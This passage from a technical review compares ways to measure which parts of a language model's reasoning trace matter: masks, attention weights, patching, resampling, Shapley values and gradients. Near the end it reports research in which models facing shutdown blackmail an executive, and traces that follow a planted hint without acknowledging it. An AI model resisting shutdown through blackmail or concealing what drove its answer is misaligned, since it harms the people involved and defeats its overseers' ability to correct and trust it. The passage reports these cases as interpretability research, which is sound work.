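The control is important because any borrowed attention weights could confuse the model. Both sets of weights came from other sums, but only the ordinary weights made the model rely on the changed number. This is strong evidence that the model reads the step differently when it contains an error, so the first experiment underestimated how much the step matters in an ordinary run.

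The result is less clear for other steps. Ordinary attention weights generally increased reliance on the changed number, but for the step that copies the final sum, both sets of borrowed weights reduced that reliance. Kang and colleagues suspect that borrowed weights damage the computation in general, and that the model still recovers the original sum because it can get it from more places.

The researchers also tried to find how the model marks a number as suspicious. Subtracting a backtracking-associated direction from the hidden state in layer 12 raised reliance from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random directions made no meaningful difference. But the hidden states of changed and unchanged numbers hardly differed along this direction on average, so they consider the finding inconclusive.

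### What this means for attention masks

The frozen-attention experiment shows that changing the attention weights can change which information a model relies on, even when the trace stays the same, as it did in all three rows of the table. An attention mask also changes these weights, so it could switch a model from one way of reaching its answer to another.

Suppose the model normally copies "19" from the pens trace. If a mask hides "19", the model may instead attend to "24" and "5" from the answer position and subtract. The answer stays the same, so the mask marks "19" as unnecessary even though the model normally uses it.

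How much the model can adapt depends on the type of mask. Under an answer-row mask, only the computation at the answer positions can change. These positions can still shift their attention, because what they attend to in one layer affects their queries in the next. Under a mask that hides a token from all later positions, the computation at every one of those positions can change.

When a mask hides some tokens, the answer position can shift its attention to the remaining ones. Freezing attention could reveal this shift. A researcher would record the answer position's attention weights without a mask, then run the model again with those weights, setting only the hidden tokens' weights to zero. The position then couldn't give the remaining tokens more weight. If the answer stays the same under the ordinary mask but changes under this one, it depended on the shift in attention. Zeroing weights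 also shrinks each head's output, so the test needs a control that removes the same amount of weight from other tokens.

This version would use weights from the same trace, because ordinary traces differ in length and wording. Kang and colleagues could use weights from other problems because their standardised traces put each number in the same place.

### What may be special about easy addition

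Kang and colleagues chose three-digit addition because the model might be able to do it without written steps, which makes it unusually easy for the model to replace a suspicious number. In one comparison, they changed only the second "511", and the next sum reflected that change 21.1% of the time. When they instead changed the earlier numbers in the trace that led to it, the next sum reflected those changes 19.5% of the time. The two figures add up to 40.6%, rather than the 100% expected if the model always used one source or the other, so the model probably often worked out the sum from the original question.

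An addition error is also easy to detect. A wrong number in a legal argument or a plan may not contradict anything else in the trace, so the model might not detect it. Hiding a token removes information without introducing a false statement, so the 73.3% and 21.1% don't indicate how strongly a model would react to a mask.

A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters followed changed numbers much more often than GPT-OSS-20B did. With other prompts, GPT-OSS-20B followed the change almost always at some steps and almost never at others, but the pattern across layers reappeared with one of those prompts.

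On harder problems, a model is less able to recompute the whole answer from the question. But Kang and colleagues expect similar reactions on these problems, because each step can still be easy by itself. Chen and colleagues' experiments on competition maths partly support this, since GPT-OSS-120B could usually recover a masked answer from the remaining numbers.

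## How masks compare with attention weights, resampling and other measures

Other methods for finding the important parts of a reasoning trace often give different results from a sparse mask. On the pens trace, "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19.", a mask on the answer rows would probably keep the final "19" and hide the rest. A method that has the model rewrite the trace would probably assign the "19" almost no importance, because the model would nearly always write it again. Both results can be correct, because the mask tests what the model can read when it answers, while rewriting tests what led it to that answer.

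### Attention weights

The alternative that requires the least compute is to measure the attention weights from the answer tokens to each trace token. The model computes these weights whenever it answers, so measuring them takes at most one extra pass. They show which positions the answer tokens attend to most, but they leave out indirect routes and the text route.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models*, added up the attention each token received from all the answer tokens. In a trace of more than 12,000 tokens, only 21.1% of the tokens scored above the mean. This doesn't show that the other tokens were unimportant. If four tokens have weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, only the first exceeds the mean of 0.25, but the other three together receive 30% of the attention.

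In a more informative test, Guo and colleagues kept the question and the highest-scoring 30% of trace tokens, then had the model answer immediately. Accuracy was nearly as high as with the full trace, and much higher than with random tokens or the lowest-scoring ones. This tests sufficiency much as a mask does, but a ranking can't remove duplicates. If the pens trace stated "19" three times and the answer attended to all three, a ranking would keep every copy, while a mask could keep one.

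Attention weights can also show how attention to the reasoning trace shifts as the model writes its answer. In *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated the average position in the trace that each answer token attended to. In correct answers to school-level maths problems, this position usually moved steadily forward, and attention kept returning to key steps. Three annotators looked for this pattern in 200 random solutions from a model with 8 billion parameters. They found it in 159 of 171 correct solutions and 3 of 26 incorrect ones, and disagreed about the remaining three.

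The pattern may not be what makes the answers correct. An answer that restates a tidy solution step by step would produce the pattern, and tidy solutions are probably correct more often. The researchers also raised accuracy by up to 2.6% by adding a vector to the models' hidden states. But they built the vector by contrasting correct solutions that showed the pattern with incorrect ones that didn't, so it may have helped for reasons other than the pattern. The answer to the pens question is a single token, so there is no movement to measure.

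Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Think Clearly*, used attention to choose which text to remove while the model was still reasoning. Every 200 tokens, they inserted a prompt telling the model to stop and summarise. They scored the earlier tokens by the attention they received from the marker that closes the trace, and discarded the stored keys and values of tokens in the lowest-scoring steps. Then they removed the prompt and let the model continue. The accuracy of a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters rose from 75.0% to 82.5% on the 40 competition problems in AMC 2023, a gain of three problems. Its average across six maths benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 63.4%.

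If these gains are real, the discarded text affected the model's answers even though it received little attention from the marker, so a low attention weight is poor evidence that a token has no influence.

### Why weights alone do not show use

An attention head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. Suppose a head gives the first token of the sequence a weight of 0.9 and the "19" in the pens trace a weight of 0.1. If the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and that of "19" has length 5, their contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5. The "19" therefore contributes more than five times as much as the first token, despite having a ninth of its weight. Later layers may then cancel either contribution or not use it.

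*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reviews earlier evidence against relying on attention weights. Jain and Wallace, for example, found that the weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance and could often be changed without substantially changing the output.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, examined attention in three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On average across all layers and heads, the answer tokens attended substantially to the reasoning but very little to the marker that closes it. Zhang and colleagues infer that the marker mainly separates the reasoning from the answer. Lan and colleagues concluded the opposite because the marker received heavy attention in deeper layers. Averaging over all layers can hide such attention, so the weights can't show which conclusion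 is right.

Individual heads can still give useful clues. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the correct answer was 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model left out the −24 after writing in its trace that "C is 0". Attention averaged over all heads fell mostly on nearby words, but one head in a middle layer attended strongly to an earlier remark that the r³ term was zero. This suggests the model had confused that term with the constant. To confirm this, a researcher would have to change or hide the remark and see whether the mistake disappeared.

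### Swapping hidden states

A token can receive strong attention without the answer depending on it, so Zhang and colleagues also used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They paired questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" with the same question about a hexagon. After aligning the two traces so that the results appeared at the same position, they swapped the hidden state there, one layer at a time.

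On their scale, 0 means the swap had no effect and 1 means the model's preference between the answers fully matched the other run's. Swapping the state at the result scored up to about 0.5, which would leave a model that was equally confident in both runs undecided between 5 and 6. So one hidden state had a large influence but didn't determine the answer by itself. The effect faded in the middle layers, at about the same depth where swapping the state at the answer position began to have an effect. This suggests that the information moves from the trace to the answer there.

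Patching tests whether the information at a position influences the answer, whereas a mask tests whether the model can do without access to other positions. They would give different results on the pens trace if keeping only "19" preserved the answer but replacing its hidden state with one for "18" didn't change the answer. Patching takes one pass for each token and layer tested, so a complete search of a 1,000-token trace in a 32-layer model would take 32,000 passes.

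### Three measures on the same traces

In Thought Anchors, Bogdan and colleagues applied three measures to the same 20 traces from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten maths problems that the model solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

**Resampling.** For each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 from just before it, where the model could write something else. A sentence's counterfactual importance is

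KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

The resampling measure counts only replacements that differ in meaning from the original sentence, since a paraphrase is little evidence of whether the sentence mattered. A replacement qualifies if its embedding (a vector that represents meaning) has a cosine similarity below 0.8 with the original's. The estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements qualify.

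Resampling takes a lot of compute. Neighbouring sentences can share continuations, but a trace of 144 sentences still needs about 14,400 continuations. If the average continuation is half as long as the trace, that is about 30 million tokens.

Some heads, called **receiver heads**, concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. To find them, Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's attention by sentence, ignored pairs fewer than four sentences apart, and calculated the kurtosis, which is high when a few values stand out from the rest. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for random heads.

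Removing 512 receiver heads, over a quarter of all the model's heads, lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%. Removing 512 heads with lower kurtosis from the same layers lowered it to 37.3%. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than other heads, but the large drop in both cases shows that removing so many heads is a drastic intervention.

**Suppression** hides one sentence at a time from all later tokens, in every layer and head, and measures how much the model's predictions for those tokens change. This takes one pass per sentence. Like other masks on all later positions, it covers direct reads and indirect routes but not the text route.

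Later work has adjusted this method. Dalton scores each span by its largest effect on any later span or on the answer, and notes that a high score doesn't necessarily mean the answer becomes less accurate. *OBC-Prune* (2026), which uses suppression to decide which parts of a model to remove, corrects for early sentences having more later tokens to affect.

The three measures agreed only weakly:

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
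|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Receiver heads and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

A correlation of 0.20 means that one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other, and 0.34 means about 12%. Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between suppression and resampling substantial, given that the two capture partly different kinds of influence and resampling is noisy. The correlation between them was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. But these correlations are too weak for one measure to replace another. They also concern effects on later sentences, not on the final answer, so we can't tell from them how well any of the three measures would agree with an answer-row mask.

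### Why resampling credits plans

When Bogdan and colleagues measured importance by resampling, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt scored higher on average than calculations, and statements of the final answer scored lowest. When they instead stopped the trace after each sentence and forced an answer, calculations had the largest effect. Both forced answers and an answer-row mask favour text that the model can use immediately.

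In one trace, the model had to work out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20. Then it wrote "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal", which led it to the correct answer, 19 bits. No other sentence in the trace had higher counterfactual importance. The paper lists five alternatives for that position, three of which led to a wrong answer.

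An answer-row mask could discard the plan, because the plan contains no result and the answer position can copy the model's later statement that the number has 19 bits. The plan affected the answer by changing the text that followed, an effect that resampling includes and a mask over finished text does not. Bogdan and Macar explain in a forum post about the work that resampling can identify a sentence that started the important computations even if that sentence performed none of them. Which sentence is relevant depends on whether someone wants to know why the model didn't answer 20 (the plan) or what it could read when it answered (the later statement).

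In the pens trace, the model would probably still reach 19 if it rewrote either equation. Resampling would therefore give every sentence a score close to zero, whereas a mask would still keep "19".

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a simpler measure called the advantage. It is the change in the probability that the model reaches its original answer, from just before a step to just after it, estimated from 50 continuations at each point. In one trace, two steps expressed similar doubts, but the first had no effect, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

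The advantage doesn't filter out replacements with the same meaning, which can make an essential step look unimportant. Suppose the model always reaches its answer with a step, never reaches it without the step, and writes the step 95% of the time. The probability of that answer is 0.95 before the step and 1 after it, so the advantage is only 0.05. Du and colleagues call a step consequential only if the change exceeds 0.1. Resampling with the filter would use only the other 5% of continuations and show that the step was decisive.

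Methods that need less computation can partly predict these results. Du and colleagues found that capable language models could identify important steps from the text better than a simple baseline, but not nearly as well as the noise in the data would allow. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* that hidden states contain more information about a step's importance than the text does. Their probes could predict importance even before the model wrote the following steps.

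### Why a single trace is not enough

Even if a model replaces a sentence, it may express the original idea later. A model that doesn't write "4 × 6 = 24" at first will probably write it soon afterwards, so we can't use its answer to learn what happens without that calculation. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the trace. They call the number of attempts the idea's resilience, and they measure the idea's effect using only traces without it.

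They applied this to a scenario in which a model learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and the model can blackmail him. They studied 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models. Sentences about self-preservation usually disappeared after one to four attempts, and their absence hardly affected the decision, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects. The researchers don't treat this as proof that self-preservation played no part, because the text may not reflect everything inside the model.

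A mask fitted to one of these traces might keep a self-preservation sentence. But if the model chooses blackmail just as often without writing that sentence, the sentence doesn't explain the decision well in general. The mask may still correctly identify what the model used in that trace, which could be what someone investigating a single incident needs.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns could prevent the blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had effects close to zero. Sentences the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. Tests that insert text a model would be unlikely to write can therefore underestimate how much its reasoning affects its behavior.

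Another experiment used 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. The researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first part of each trace into a prompt without the hint, then had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. A sparse mask would be poorly suited to finding this influence, because it would probably keep the sentence that states the wrong answer and miss the bias spread across many earlier choices.

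Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the amount of computation it needs, which makes it better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

### Dividing credit between tokens

Shapley values come from game theory and divide credit among contributors whose effects can overlap. A token's Shapley value is the average amount that revealing it raises the probability of the answer, taken over every possible order of revealing the trace's tokens one at a time.

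In the invented figures used earlier for the pens trace, the probability of "19" was 0.30 from the question alone, 0.95 with only the written "19" visible, and 0.60 with only "24" and "5" visible. If we assume it is 0.98 with all three visible and treat "24" and "5" as one unit, we can calculate Shapley values. Revealing the written "19" adds 0.65 if it is revealed first and 0.38 if second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.515. Revealing the pair adds 0.30 if first and 0.03 if second, so its Shapley value is 0.165. A mask would keep "19" and give the pair no credit. If the trace contained two interchangeable copies of "19", Shapley values would split the credit equally between them, while a mask would keep one and hide the other.

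Leo Gao (2023), in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, chose Shapley values because a model may combine several copies of a number, somewhat like a vote, so that changing any one copy has little effect. In a sample trace, attributions were more spread out for GPT-4 than for older, less capable models. Gao replaced hidden numbers with underscores, which gives the model unusual text. He also warns that the values may not match how information flows inside the model. The number of combinations doubles with every token, so longer traces require estimates from random samples.

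Cohen-Wang and colleagues' AT2 method does most of the computation in advance. The researchers used attention masks to hid random halves of the earlier tokens and measured how the probability of the model's response changed. They then fitted a coefficient for each attention head, so that a weighted sum of a token's attention weights predicted the effect of hiding it. Training took about 64,000 forward passes, with 32 masks for each of 2,000 examples. After that, analysing a new response takes less than half the time of one forward pass.

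On the reasoning traces of a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, AT2 predicted the effects of hiding text better than average attention or gradients, and about as well as a separate model fitted to many masks for each response. But AT2 relies on the response's direct attention to each token. If the answer to the pens question attended only to "19", AT2 would give "24" a score of zero, even if hiding "24" from the whole trace would change the answer.

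*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no access to a model's attention. The method estimates how much each part of a given trace affects the probability of later parts, using a number of passes proportional to the number of parts. In tests on four reasoning models, its results matched the models' behaviour better than those of alternative methods.

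### Gradients

Gradients measure how much the answer would change if each token's input vector changed slightly. Jia and colleagues calculate the size of this gradient for every token and compare the question's share of the total with the trace's share. This takes one forward and one backward pass. The gradient includes both direct reads and indirect routes, since changing an input vector affects every later hidden state.

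Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with a distilled DeepSeek model. They prefer gradients because the gradient shares agreed with how often each model acknowledged hints, while the mask-based measure did not. But they compared only two models, and acknowledging a hint is not the same as relying on the trace. The trace's gradient share can also grow just because the trace has more tokens.

If the model could answer the pens question without its trace, a mask could hide the whole trace without changing the answer. The gradient might still be concentrated on "19", because it is computed from a run in which the model could read that token.

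Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, score necessity and sufficiency separately. Their method, MIST, defines a token's necessity as the drop in the answer's log-probability when the token's hidden states are set to zero. It measures sufficiency by inserting the token's hidden state at the final position of a run that has no reasoning trace and recording how much the answer's log-probability rises. Testing every token this way would be slow, so MIST uses gradients to estimate all the scores with two backward passes per trace.

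On 100 maths traces, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. The overlap between their top 30% of tokens was 0.28, and random rankings would give about 0.30 if overlap means the fraction of tokens the two groups share. In the pens trace, the final "19" could score high on sufficiency because its hidden state contains the result, but low on necessity because the model can repeat the subtraction. A mask that keeps "19" would measure only its sufficiency.

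Zhao and colleagues used the scores to shorten traces, then fine-tuned models on the shortened versions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 2.4% with MIST and by 35.1% and 45.2% with two attention-based methods. On the harder MATH-500, a Llama model's accuracy rose by 1.2% with MIST and fell by 2.6% and 6.6% with the attention-based methods. Attention was a worse guide in both cases, but the gap was much larger for the Qwen model on GSM8K.

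### The measures side by side

The costs below are for analysing one trace. "Pass" means a forward pass unless the table states otherwise.

| Measure | Question it answers | Routes included | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-row mask | Which positions are enough for the model to produce its answer? | Direct reads | One pass over the trace, then many cheap steps on the answer tokens |
| Fitted mask on all later positions, as in AtManRL | Which tokens must later positions be able to read? | Direct reads and indirect routes | Equivalent to about 400 passes for 200 steps |
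| Attention weights | Which positions does the answer attend to most? | Direct reads, ignoring the values | At most one pass |
| Activation patching | Does the information in this hidden state influence the answer? | Direct reads and indirect routes after the patched layer | One pass per token and layer |
| Sentence suppression | How do later predictions change if no later token can attend to this sentence? | Direct reads and indirect routes | One pass per sentence |
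| Resampling | Would the answer change if the model wrote something else here? | All, including the text route | About 100 continuations per sentence |
| Shapley values, with numbers blanked out | How much credit does each token deserve, given the others? | Direct reads and indirect routes | 2ⁿ passes for n tokens, or fewer with random sampling |
| AT2 | How much would hiding this token probably lower the answer's probability? | Direct reads, and indirect routes only as far as direct attention predicts them | Less than half a pass, after about 64,000 for training |
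| Gradient shares | Is the answer more sensitive to the question or to the trace? | Direct reads and indirect routes | One forward and one backward pass |
| MIST | Does the answer need this token's hidden state, and how much does that state help without the trace? | Direct reads and indirect routes for necessity; the token's own hidden state for sufficiency | Two forward and two backward passes |
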